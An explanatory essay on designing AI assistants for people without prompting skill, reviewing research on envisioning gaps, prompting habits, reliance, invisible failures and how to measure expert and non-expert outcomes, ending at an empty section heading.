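# Designing AI assistants for people without prompting skill

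## What prompting skill is and who lacks it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers whatever a person types into it. Almost anybody can get an answer, but people who know how to ask tend to get better ones. The others rarely find out what they missed, because they see only the answer they got. Designers of assistants for ordinary users have to decide how much of that difference the product should make up, and how.

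### The parts of an assistant

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that a company has trained on a very large body of text. *How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prompting for readers outside AI research, explains that the model turns the typed text into a form it can process, then repeatedly predicts which words are most likely to follow until it has a complete sentence or several paragraphs. The same text can produce different answers on different tries, and a slight rewording can also change the answer. If a user asks only when to visit Paris, the reply may be hasty and general, but adding that they like the off-season and want reasons will probably bring it closer to what they need.

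A prompt is all the text a person gives the model, including anything pasted in. If someone pastes an article and types "Summarize it", the article is part of the prompt. Qian Yang, a Cornell researcher, said in *Community Perspective*, an interview for the AI2050 research fellowship programme, that many users don't realise they are prompting and instruct ChatGPT as they would another human.

The user's words are also not the first thing the model receives. The maker of the product puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of them. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's own web, desktop and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation. It supplies recent information, such as which models the company now offers, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic publishes one version of the core text and leaves others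 unpublished, including those for chats with web search. There seem to be further layers. When Willison, a software developer who writes a weblog, asked Claude about an instruction missing from the published text, the reply described extra blocks for memory, past chats and search. (A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, though this one fits what Anthropic says.)

A default is what the product does when the user changes nothing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls the model's defaults "overridable starting points", meaning its best guesses at what to do when nobody has stated a preference. The way someone writes may be enough to change the model's tone, but only an explicit instruction should change its commitment to truthfulness. Other defaults belong to the product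 around the model, such as whether it remembers earlier conversations. Defaults matter most to people who don't know they can change them. Someone who has never thought to ask for a shorter or more cautious answer gets the length and caution the maker chose.

### Knowing how to ask and knowing the subject

Prompting skill means knowing what to tell a model, how to check its answer and how to correct it. It is easy to confuse with knowing the subject. If a nurse who has never used a chatbot and a programmer who uses one all day each have a rash on the forearm, the nurse probably knows more about rashes but has less skill at asking a model about one.

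A nurse types "itchy rash on arm, what cream?" into an AI assistant. The nurse knows from years of work that the answer depends on how long the rash has been there, whether it is spreading, and whether there is a fever or a new medicine. But a colleague would see the arm or ask, so the nurse may not think to include these facts. The nurse can at least tell whether the AI's answer is sensible or dangerous.

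A programmer with a medical question might write a long, orderly description, ask the assistant what else it needs to know, and repeat the question in a new conversation to see whether the answer changes. But without medical knowledge, the programmer can't tell when the answer leaves out something important. For example, a fever with a rash that doesn't fade when pressed needs urgent care, and someone who doesn't know this won't notice if it is missing from the answer.

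The nurse is a non-expert user and the programmer an expert user, even though the nurse knows far more about rashes. The nurse would gain most from an assistant that asks for the missing facts, and the programmer from an answer that spells out its own warning signs. A person's education or occupation is a poor guide to which kind of help they need.

### Three things a user may not know

In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) give a more detailed account of what goes wrong before and after someone presses Enter. They start from the design theorist Donald Norman's standard model of how people use machines, which has seven stages, from setting a goal to judging the result. Software designers could mostly take the second stage, forming an intention, for granted, because someone who clicks the Bold button has already decided which words should be bold. A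 chat box has no such buttons, so users have to put their intention into words, and to do that well they have to foresee what the model could do with those words. Subramonyam and colleagues call this work envisioning and divide the difficulty into three gaps, which they illustrate with a toast for a friend's retirement.

**What the task should be (the capability gap).** A user who types "Write a toast for Taylor" has stated a goal but left most of the task open, including whether the toast is for family or colleagues, whether it should tease or thank Taylor, and whether it should last one minute or five. People who write their own toast settle these details as they go, but people who delegate it must settle them in advance, without the reminders that come from writing. Subramonyam and colleagues compare this to explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one.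 A prompt like the toast request, which leaves out something the assistant needs to answer well, is an underspecified request.

**How to instruct the model (the instruction gap).** A user who knows the toast should be warm and have some humour still has to write a prompt that produces the right kind of each. "Make it funny" might produce puns, or a roast that embarrasses everyone. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that small changes in wording can lead to quite different outputs, and experienced users gradually learn what a word like "punchy" does. The paper's fuller version of the request specifies a toast of about five minutes, with a humorous twist, for a best friend, Taylor, at a retirement party, and includes wishing Taylor well on the golf course.

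The intentionality gap is the difficulty of knowing what to expect back from the model. Suppose a user types five words and gets a fluent toast within seconds. Without a plan made beforehand to compare it with, the user will struggle to say whether the model could do better or how, and may simply accept the draft. Revising may not help, since people tend to fixate on the first version they see and make small repairs when a different toast would have been better.

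A short prompt can still be a sensible choice, because envisioning takes effort and an adequate answer is enough for many requests. With experience, users learn when the effort is worthwhile.

The framework is based on cognitive psychology and an analysis of existing interfaces, so it identifies the gaps but doesn't measure them. Some also look likely to last longer than others. The instruction gap should shrink as models get better at working out what loosely worded requests mean. The capability gap is harder to close, because however skilled a model is with language, it can't know that Taylor plays golf unless the user says so or the product remembers it from an earlier conversation. The intentionality gap is in the user's own thinking, and a better-written draft may even make it harder to notice.

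### "Why Johnny Can't Prompt"

A few months before that framework appeared, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reported a study of people struggling with prompts. The team, which included Yang, built BotDesigner, a tool for making a chatbot by writing instructions in ordinary language, without code, and testing how it handled unexpected inputs. It ran on GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. Ten people used the tool to try to build a tutorial chatbot: four professional programmers, three amateur programmers, and three people with little or no programming experience.

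The participants tried prompts as ideas came to them and struggled to make robust, systematic progress. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues saw the same troubles that earlier researchers had found when people without training write programs or train machine-learning systems. Participants often ended up with what Yang calls a brittle prompt, one that works for some inputs and fails for others. They also carried over the manners of human conversation. They were polite to the model, and they resisted repeating an instruction because it felt rude, even after the researchers told them that repetition helped. For example, saying "be succinct" three times made GPT-3 more likely to be succinct.

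The study had only ten participants, so it can show that a habit exists but not how common it is among ordinary users. The participants were also writing instructions for a bot that would have to handle conversations they could not foresee, which is closer to writing a system prompt than to asking a question. Making a bot work across hundreds of strangers' inputs is much harder than getting one good output, which is all that someone who wants a toast written needs. The study therefore probably overstates how badly people do at everyday requests.

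Some of the 2023 study's findings are also specific to GPT-3. Whether repeating something in a prompt helps depends on the model, so the study alone doesn't justify teaching repetition as a general skill. The same is true of its finding that politeness is a hindrance. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, cite later work by Yin and colleagues (2024) in which rude prompts could lower a model's performance and moderate politeness mostly worked best, though the best level varied by model and language.

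The standard advice to include examples of the output you want now helps with some models but not others. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tabulates several such results. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that examples in the prompt consistently made its R1 model perform worse. A 2026 comparison on programming tasks found that structured prompting techniques helped newer GPT models less than older ones, or made them perform worse, while the Chinese Qwen models still benefited from examples. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) concludes that a good prompt for GPT-4o is not necessarily a good prompt for GPT-5, and that detailed instructions on how to reason can hinder a capable model. Developers have also trained models to do some of what prompts once had to request. Earlier versions of OpenAI's guidelines told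 models to show their work on hard calculations before giving an answer. By March 2026, according to OpenAI, its models learned to do this in training without the advice.

The finding about method seems much less tied to GPT-3. People try a few things and stop when one appears to work, and a better model doesn't change that. It may even encourage the habit, since early tries succeed more often. Technical ability is also not the same as prompting skill, since seven of the ten participants could program, at least as amateurs, and the group as a whole still struggled.

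### What users do now

Prompts to ChatGPT have become somewhat less polite and less explicit. Šekrst and Karlić compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that ordinary users had chosen to share. The share of requests with a polite marker such as "please" fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. The drop in explicitness was larger. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share naming the action (translate, summarise) fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Follow-up messages like "try again" account for some of that drop, but the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

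Users may be leaving out verbs because they have learned, correctly, that the model will work out what they want, so the change is not simply a decline in skill. For example, "To English" typed under a paragraph of Spanish is clear without a verb. But the study counts only verbs, and a missing fact about the user is often harder to recover from context than a missing verb. The number of ChatGPT users also grew a great deal between the two years, so the shift may come from new users as much as from changed habits. In a small preliminary sample from a forum where enthusiasts trade prompting advice, Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trend, towards fuller and more explicit prompts. If that holds up, the prompts of expert and non-expert users are becoming less alike. How much their results differ would have to be measured separately.

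Dated evidence suggests that people don't necessarily get better at prompting with use. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how 7,955 users phrased requests, regardless of topic, across about 140,000 chat sessions from April 2023 to May 2024. Users settled into a pattern within a handful of sessions and mostly kept it. Phrasings from their earliest sessions recurred 5 to 50 times more often. People began experimenting again after a switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the habits can change. These are correlations, and a stable habit could be a good one, but designers can't assume that a year of using an assistant has improved someone's prompting.

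A more recent picture comes from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which looked for signs of skilled use in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. The figures are lopsided across the three parts of prompting skill:

| Part of the skill | What the user visibly did | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | Made the goal clear before asking for help | 51.1% |
| Telling | Said who the output was for | 17.6% |
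| Checking | Noticed that the model might lack context | 20.3% |
| Checking | Questioned reasoning that didn't hold up | 15.8% |
| Checking | Checked facts that mattered | 8.7% |
| Correcting | Refined the work over several turns | 85.7% |

The last figure overstates how often users refine their requests, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which almost always involve some refining. The checking figures could be too low, because people may check facts in another window or in their heads, which the logs don't record. They could also be too high for the wider public, because Anthropic thinks its sample leans towards early adopters who are already comfortable with AI. When Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or a piece of code, users gave more direction at the start but checked facts less often, in 5.5% of conversations compared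 with 9.2% of others. This is roughly what the intentionality gap would lead us to expect, although users might also have tested the code elsewhere.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Whether so little checking causes harm depends on how often the answers are wrong and what people do with them. Three terms distinguish these questions.

Trust is what a user believes about an assistant's reliability. Researchers usually measure it by asking.

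Reliance is whether the user acts on an answer, and researchers measure it by watching what people do. This can differ from what users say about the assistant. Someone may rate an assistant highly in a survey and still phone the pharmacist before taking a pill, or call it unreliable and then paste its paragraph into a letter without reading it.

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. It differs from relying less. If a warning label leads people to reject a wrong dose and a right dose equally often, they have become more cautious without getting any better at telling the two apart. (There are several formulas for this, which belong with the methods for measuring it.)

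Prompting skill only partly helps people rely on AI appropriately, because judging an answer often also requires knowledge of the subject. In the AI2050 interview, Yang gives the example of a person who asks ChatGPT three questions, gets three answers that sound correct, and concludes that it can give medical advice. A doctor could tell whether the answers were right, but three questions would be too few even for a doctor to draw that conclusion.

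## Deciding whom the assistant is for

A design team can respond to users' lack of prompting skill in several ways. It can build for non-experts by default and keep controls available for experts. It can leave the product much as it is and teach people to use it. It can also ask users to take a more active part in the work, or sell different products to different people and prohibit some uses. Most teams will combine these approaches, so they need to know the drawbacks of each and whom they affect. The best-known recent argument for helping ordinary users comes from OpenAI, which also earns more when those users use its models more.

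### The capability overhang

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. It argues that models have improved faster than people have changed how they work, so a few users hand over long, difficult tasks while most still ask quick questions. If that's right, ordinary users could gain a great deal without better models.

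The main evidence comes from ChatGPT's logs. According to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report aimed at governments, a power user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user on the same $20-a-month plan. Reasoning tokens are the text a model generates for itself while it works towards an answer.

This is weak evidence of lost value. Somebody who wants a pancake recipe and gets a good one has missed nothing, even if the model did very little thinking. Some people also have more work for AI to do than others, so there would be a gap even if everyone had the same skill. OpenAI says that thinking is only one proxy for how deeply people use AI. It also measures computing consumed, which is what OpenAI sells.

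The idea has support outside the labs, though. Ethan Mollick, who writes a newsletter about working with AI, thinks people barely use what current models can do. In *The Overhang* (2026), he describes asking GPT-6 Astra to turn *Zork*, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a 3D game, a job that would have taken people weeks. Mollick chose the project and knew *Zork* well enough to see where the model went wrong. On this account, part of the gap between what models can do and what people use them for depends on users' knowledge of their subject, which a better interface can't supply.

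OpenAI has proposed two kinds of remedy. One is to change the product. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of product, plans a "super-assistant" that remembers a person's goals, connects to the services they use and offers help before they ask. Such an assistant could already know that Taylor plays golf, and could suggest tasks that the user would never have thought to request. The other remedy focuses more on people. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, offers governments AI tools for schools, skills training and certificates.

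### Low use may mean a weak product

The technology analyst Benedict Evans interprets the same low use differently. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he writes that talk of a capability gap looks like "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit". A product has product-market fit when enough people want to keep using it. Four in five ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of under three a day. Evans argues that if people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week, a better model may not change that. They may not know what to type into a blank screen, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

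These explanations overlap. Being stuck in front of a blank screen is very close to what Subramonyam and colleagues call the capability gap, so Evans partly agrees that users don't know what to ask for, but treats this as a fault in the product. Simo would change the product too, so the objection only slightly weakens the case for better defaults. It weakens the case for training more, because a course in using a product that people don't need wastes their time.

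A team can't tell from low use alone which explanation is right. It could find out by showing a random group of light users one worked example from their own lives, such as planning a week's meals around a food allergy, and checking a month later how they use the assistant. If they have come back with new tasks of their own, they probably lacked ideas or skill. If they used the example once and left, Evans is probably right about them.

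Some newer evidence suggests that better models do change use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that requests from business users to large reasoning models tripled in seven months. But people in technical fields use these models more, and employers may be urging workers to use them, so the increase is a poor guide to what someone who opens ChatGPT twice a week at home will do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has blamed old habits for slow adoption, according to TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026). That fits the finding that users settle into a way of phrasing requests within a few sessions, but a habit of not using something can also come from a sensible judgement that it isn't useful.

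OpenAI has a clear commercial interest in getting people to use ChatGPT more. According to Evans, only 5% of its users pay. Advertising helps cover the cost of the others and lets OpenAI give them more expensive models in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more. OpenAI presents this ad-supported free tier as a way to widen access. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar case shortly before Simo, and that OpenAI needs much better products to justify higher prices. This commercial interest doesn't make the overhang argument wrong, but it is a good reason not to adopt amount of use as the goal. Simo says ChatGPT should deliver the most value without being the app people spend the most time on, but time is much easier to measure than value.

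### What a simple default costs experts

Designing software for beginners is an old idea. Carroll and Carrithers (1984), in *Training wheels in a user interface*, blocked the advanced functions of a commercial word processor for new users. Choosing a blocked function only displayed a message that it wasn't available. These users learned the program substantially faster than a control group with the full version, and did better on a comprehension test afterwards. The control group spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the training version made impossible.

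That result doesn't fully carry over to a chat box. A word processor has a menu, so the researchers could list users' likely mistakes in advance and block them, but nobody can list everything a person might leave out of a question about a rash. An assistant's defaults have to shape what it asks before answering, what it assumes and what it puts first in the answer.

The ethical case for such defaults is stronger. The behavioural economics paper *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) proposed a test called asymmetric paternalism. A rule passes if it helps people who would otherwise decide badly and does little or no harm to people who decide well. The paper discusses areas such as retirement savings and consumer protection, but the test also suits software defaults, which can give non-experts a better answer without their having to know that a setting exists,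 while leaving experts free to change it.

In *Progressive Disclosure*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen recommends a first screen with the few controls that most tasks need, and a clearly labelled second level for the rest. By his estimate, this adds one click for experts. Nielsen also doubts that experts are a separate group. Most people learn enough to get their work done and then stop, so an "expert" is usually a regular user with a rare task. On this view, designers should sort controls by how often people need them, and everyone benefits from both levels.

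One click is the right price only under certain conditions:

- **The expert can see the default.** If an assistant silently shortens its answers or uses a weaker model, an expert sees only a disappointing answer and may blame the model.
- **The change lasts.** Someone who starts 30 conversations a day will resent a setting that returns to its default in each one.
- **A control exists at all.** When OpenAI removed the choice of older models from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5, users who had relied on that choice had nothing to click, and many protested.

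Some drawbacks remain even then. Engineers who work on suggestions for beginners have less time to build tools for experts. A company may also train the model into a habit, such as adding cautions, that an instruction to stop may only partly reverse. Still, these drawbacks seem small compared with the harm done when somebody acts on a wrong answer, provided the team meets the three conditions.

### Who pays for an error nobody notices

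If a user notices that an answer is wrong, they can correct the assistant, complain or leave. In an invisible failure, the conversation doesn't give the user what they needed, and the user shows no sign of noticing. The failure harms the user or someone else, such as a child who gets the wrong dose. The company that made the assistant may face no consequences, since it never hears about the mistake.

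User feedback can give a product team a distorted picture of how well its assistant works. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found that most failures in older ChatGPT conversations drew no visible reaction. Its simulation with newer models suggests that failures are now rarer but still mostly invisible. Suppose a team makes the assistant ask a question before answering. Experts who find the question tedious will complain, but non-experts whom it saves from a bad answer won't thank the team, because they don't know what would have happened without it. If the team goes by complaints, it will remove a question that was helping non-experts.

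*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) concludes that designers should stop trying to remove all effort from using AI. In the paper's data, users who are good with AI refine their goals and challenge the answers, while beginners tend to accept what they get. Potts and Sudhof therefore argue that builders are designing "not just model behavior but user behavior", and that products should draw everyone into the more active style, even though users may be less satisfied in the moment.

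The argument rests on a correlation, and it omits a condition: getting people to push back is useful only if they know enough to do it. Asking the programmer with the rash "Is this correct?" doesn't help, because the programmer doesn't know which warning signs are missing, but anybody can answer "Do you have a fever?" So a product should ask for effort that draws on what users know, usually facts about their own situation.

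A product can also do part of the expert's job. Anthropic suggests that users give Claude instructions such as "Tell me what you're uncertain about", but in its study of Claude conversations, users said how they wanted Claude to work with them only 30% of the time. If an instruction is good advice for nearly everyone, the assistant could follow it by default. Users tend to check work less when it looks finished, so a completed document is a sensible place for the assistant to point out what it is uncertain about.

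Two pieces of Nielsen's advice can conflict. Nielsen advises never hiding information that a decision depends on, such as price or risk, but also advises opening answers with a verdict and leaving the "error bars" for people who ask for them. That is probably fine for a question about website design. For a question about tax or medicine, the decision depends partly on how likely the answer is to be wrong, so by Nielsen's own rule that likelihood belongs at the top.

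How much effort an assistant should ask of its users depends on the stakes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, so each check costs about six cents. A check that prevents $200 mistakes pays for itself if it catches one in every 3,600 uses. If the worst outcome is a dollar's worth of annoyance, it has to catch one in every 18. These figures assume that people read the check. If only one in ten does, the $200 mistake has to occur once in every 360 uses for the check to pay for itself, and people read less carefully when the same check appears everywhere. Designers can therefore be right to remove friction for some requests and add it for others in the same product.

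### Teaching people, separating products and restricting uses

The best argument for teaching users is that they must make some judgements themselves whatever the product does, such as which parts of a sensitive memo to write by hand. Anthropic gives this reasoning for its Claude Academy courses, which teach general attitudes, such as "verify in proportion to the stakes", that should outlast any particular model and work with other companies' products.

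Anthropic also concedes that one skill it used to teach, describing your audience, matters less now because Claude will ask when it needs to know. A skill that a product can make unnecessary within a year or two is a poor basis for a course. Courses also reach only some users. Anthropic counts millions of visitors a month who come to its site to learn about AI, but ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by early 2026. Nielsen (2026), in *UX Roundup*, recalls John Carroll's finding at IBM that users don't read instructions because they want to get on with the task, and says virtually every study since has confirmed it. Experiments can test whether training improves people's results, but a team can't assume that most of its users have had any.

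Separate products make sense when two groups need different safeguards. OpenAI, for example, offers ChatGPT Health to consumers and ChatGPT for Healthcare to hospitals and clinics. A clinic can review what its staff do with an answer, and nobody does that for a person at home. But this split sorts people by occupation rather than prompting skill, so the nurse would get the professional product and still type "itchy rash on arm, what cream?" Nielsen also objects that "lite" and "pro" editions give the company two sets of code and documentation to maintain.

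Restricting a use goes further, since it overrides the user's choice. The case for it comes from general debates about regulation. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* summarises the view of scholars, including Sarah Conly, who defend what he calls coercive paternalism. They argue that people make mistakes that can endanger their lives, and that nudges, which leave every option open, often do little good. If so, it seems odd to insist on keeping the dangerous option available.

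A restriction fails the test of asymmetric paternalism if it takes something valuable from people who would have used it well. OpenAI's report on the overhang describes Mark Jeffrey, a Belgian IT professional with cancer who used ChatGPT to translate medical reports, interpret lab results and work out how to get a treatment that his country didn't reimburse. OpenAI chose a success story, and nobody knows how many patients similar help misled. But a rule against discussing treatment would have denied help to Jeffrey as well as to them. Restrictions on actions are easier to defend than restrictions on information. An assistant that explains a treatment but can't order the drug lets the user consider it and gives a doctor a chance to catch a mistake.

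### A procedure for a design team

A team can settle most of this by answering four questions in order.

1. **Who are the users?** Describe them by prompting skill and by knowledge of the subject. Job titles and payment plans are poor substitutes. Reading a few hundred real opening messages is better, counting how many leave out a fact that would change the answer.
2. **What does an unnoticed error cost, and who pays?** Ask this about the most common tasks and also about the rare ones that could do the most harm. If nobody would ever find out about an error, complaints are no guide, and the team will have to review samples of conversations itself.
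3. **Can the user undo it, and until when?** There is usually a moment after which a mistake gets much harder to fix, such as sending, paying or swallowing. The most demanding check belongs just before that moment. Nielsen likewise wants an assistant to wait for approval before it spends money, emails someone or deletes files.
4. **Which controls stay within reach?** For every default that the earlier answers led to, decide whether an expert can see it, change it in one step and keep the change. A few checks should have no off switch, namely those that guard against costly errors that the user can't undo.

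Nielsen suggests testing the result with five novices and five experts. The novices should be able to complete the main tasks unaided, and the experts should find the advanced controls within seconds. This tests whether people can use the product but won't reveal invisible failures, so someone who knows the subject also has to check the answers the novices ended up with.

The table applies the second and third questions to a general chatbot and to a tax helper that prepares and files returns.

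| Product and task | Error the user could miss | Can the user undo it? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: write a retirement toast | The tone is wrong for the guests | Yes, until the party | Answer at once |
| Chatbot: suggest a cream for a rash | The answer omits a warning sign | Perhaps not | Ask about fever and new medicines, and put warning signs first |
| Chatbot: send an email it has drafted | It promises something the user didn't intend | No | Show the email and wait for approval |
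| Tax helper: say whether a laptop is deductible | It assumes the wrong kind of employment | Yes, until filing | Ask about employment first |
| Tax helper: file the return | Some income or a deduction is missing | Partly, with a corrected return | List the facts used and wait for confirmation |

A general chatbot's users could be anyone. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported in 2025 that use had spread well beyond early adopters and that most conversations were about everyday tasks. The team should assume that users have no prompting skill, and can assume nothing about their subject knowledge. The stakes vary so much between requests that the default level of caution has to depend on the request. Choice of model, length of answer, memory and standing instructions can all be one click away for experts, because a bad setting usually just produces a worse draft. The product might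 also let experts turn off approval for a narrow kind of action, such as filing newsletters in a folder, but not for sending messages to strangers.

Most users of a tax assistant prepare one return a year, so they get little practice with either the tool or the subject. Accountants may use it too, and they know tax but may have no prompting skill. Someone who types "can I claim my laptop?" hasn't given the most important fact, which is whether they are self-employed or an employee. In the United States, a self-employed person can usually deduct the business share of the cost, while an employee usually can't deduct any of it. A wrong "yes" may lead to a bill long afterwards, but a wrong "no" is worse in one respect, because the user pays too much and tax offices seldom tell people that they forgot a deduction.

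A blank chat box is probably the wrong way to start this product, which is Evans's point on a small scale. A short interview works better, because the user knows the answer to every question. The chat box can stay beside it for questions about the interview. Before filing, the helper should list the facts behind the return in plain words ("self-employed, laptop used 60% for work"), since a user who can't check the tax law can still notice if the 60% is wrong. Returns with complications that the team hasn't tested, such as foreign income, should go to a human adviser. An accountant should be able to skip the interview, enter figures directly and see the rule behind each line, but should still see the list of facts, because accountants can mistype numbers too.

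## Measuring the gap between expert and non-expert users

Requiring every user of a tax helper to go through an interview only makes sense if people without prompting skill would otherwise get noticeably worse results. This difference is hard to measure. A fair comparison must give expert and non-expert users the same task and have someone other than the assistant check their results. The largest studies use logs of whatever people happened to ask, so they do neither. Some smaller studies meet both requirements but have too few participants to detect a modest gap.

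### Success among long-time users

For *Learning curves*, a report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February 2026. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The long-time users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. (The report's summary gives 10%, presumably as a relative difference.)

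Long-time users also ask for different things. The requests with the highest average time since sign-up included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for a start-up. Those with the lowest included haikus, sports scores and ideas for party food. So the analysts repeated the comparison with more held equal:

| What the comparison holds equal | Gap in success | Explanation it removes |
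|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 points | None |
| The task | 3 points | Long-time users bring tasks that Claude is better at |
| The task, model, type of use and country | 4 points | They also choose other models, use Claude more for work or live elsewhere |

Comparing users within narrow groups of requests, such as financial analysis of specific companies, holds the task roughly equal. This removes about two of the five points, but some of what it removes may be skill, because knowing which jobs to give a model and which model to pick is part of using AI well. Tasks also still vary within a group. One person in the financial group may want a single ratio from a balance sheet, while another wants a valuation of a company with three subsidiaries.

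The rise from 3 to 4 points suggests that long-time users were at a slight disadvantage on the added factors, perhaps because they bring more work tasks and fewer personal questions. The change is small, though, and may mean very little.

Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. When Anthropic (2026) introduced this measure in its January report, *Economic primitives*, it compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and found them "directionally accurate". By this measure, 67% of conversations in Claude's own apps succeeded in November 2025. The rate was 78% for help with managing everyday life and 61% for software development. Software is harder, but part of the difference could be that Claude detects coding failures more easily. Users paste error messages from broken code back into the chat, while bad advice about a landlord may leave no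 trace in the transcript.

That is a serious weakness for studying non-expert users. If a newcomer accepts a wrong answer, says thanks and leaves, Claude may well count the conversation as a success, and the true gap would then be larger than 4 points. The 4-point figure could also overstate the gap, since long-time users may say more clearly what they wanted and whether they got it, which makes their successes easier to recognise.

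Time since sign-up is also a rough measure of prompting skill. Someone who joined in 2024 and has asked five questions since counts as a long-time user, while someone who has used ChatGPT daily for three years counts as new if they joined Claude last month. Both errors make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

Two other problems could make the gap larger. People who signed up early may have been more technical to begin with, and those who signed up early and then quit are missing from the data. Quitting alone could produce a gap almost as large as the measured one. Suppose 100 people join, half of them succeed in 70% of their conversations and half in 60%, and nobody improves. Newcomers then average 65%. If four in five of the less successful half quit within six months, the people who remain average 68.3%, which is 3.3 points higher.

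Anthropic acknowledges both problems and says only that the result is consistent with people learning by doing. In its June report on the same data series, Anthropic (2026) used time on Claude as a proxy for enthusiasm. That interpretation seems just as reasonable, so the 3 to 5 points are a difference between two mixed groups of Claude users and shouldn't be taken as the effect of practice.

### Failures that users notice and failures they miss

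A success rate doesn't show whether users noticed the failures. Potts and Sudhof studied this in 100,000 English conversations from 2023 and 2024. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who got free use of ChatGPT in return for sharing them. Claude Opus 4.6 detected some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. The user reacted in 12% of those, for instance by correcting the model or repeating the request, and didn't react in 79%. The other 9% were mixed. For example, a user might correct a wrong date but miss that the model had dropped a requirement.

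The most common invisible failure was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the user leaves with the request unresolved and doesn't say so. The next most common were the silent mismatch, in which the model answers a slightly different question from the one the user meant, and the confidence trap, in which the model confidently states something false and the user accepts it. The walkaway is the hardest to identify because a user who stops typing may be disappointed, satisfied or interrupted.

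#### How the models labelled skill and failure

In a second study, from April 2026, Potts and Sudhof asked how these failures vary with prompting skill, which they call fluency. They sampled about 1,000 conversations for each month from May 2023 to July 2025, or about 27,000 in all. The main results use 20,969 of these, leaving out about 6,000 that came from two unusual sources, a viral recipe for image prompts and what seems to have been a bot in a gaming chat.

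Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each transcript for 17 signs of fluency, such as refining a request over several turns, and 7 signs of its absence, such as passively accepting an answer. It then rated the user's fluency as high, moderate, low or minimal. The method draws on Anthropic's *AI fluency index* and, like the index, doesn't measure anything users do outside the chat. According to The Decoder, only 11 of the 24 behaviours in the framework behind the index show up in a chat.

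To label the failures, three models first tagged each conversation with signals, such as a factual error or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then decided from those signals whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted. In the earlier study, two models working from the same list of signals agreed on 94% of the final labels, but that mostly shows that they interpreted the list in the same way. The models agreed much less about whether a conversation contained a factual error, with a kappa of 0.49 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

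#### The arithmetic of invisible failures

The most fluent users had a failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. But the fluent users' failures were less likely to go unnoticed, so their higher failure rate isn't by itself an argument against prompting skill. Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, or about 20 in every 100 conversations (24 × 0.856). Among the most fluent, 22.1% were invisible, or about 14 in every 100 conversations (64 × 0.221). The table shows the remaining figures, with the mixed row calculated by subtraction.

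| Per 100 conversations | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found | 76.0 | 36.0 |
| Visible failure | 2.9 | 37.8 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Invisible failure | 20.5 | 14.1 |

The most fluent users reacted to at least part of the problem in 78% of their failed conversations, compared with 14% for the least fluent users.

The comparison of 20 for the least fluent users with 14 for the most fluent is not very secure, because it leaves out mixed conversations, which also contain something the user missed. Including them changes the totals to about 21 and 26, which reverses the order. It isn't clear which totals are right. A person who fixed the main error and overlooked a small one is better off than a person who noticed nothing, but the labels don't distinguish serious failures from trivial ones.

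The two groups also brought different tasks. On a five-point scale of complexity, the most fluent users' tasks averaged 3.1 and the least fluent users' 1.5. Potts and Sudhof therefore ran a regression that compares conversations of similar complexity, length and subject area, and found a modest advantage for fluency. Each step up the four-level fluency scale adds 0.111 to the log-odds of success, so the three steps from minimal to high multiply the odds by about 1.4. This would raise an average conversation's chance of success from 67% to about 74%. But each extra point of complexity multiplies the odds by 0.6, which helps explain why fluent users fail more often overall.

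I would be wrong to treat those seven points as the value of skill.

Conversations often get longer because something went wrong and the user is trying to fix it, so comparing conversations of equal length hides part of what fluent users do. Success here also means the models found no sign of failure anywhere, so a user who catches an error in the second message and gets a perfect answer in the third would still count as having failed. The 64% figure therefore overstates how often expert users leave without what they wanted.

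#### Is the result circular?

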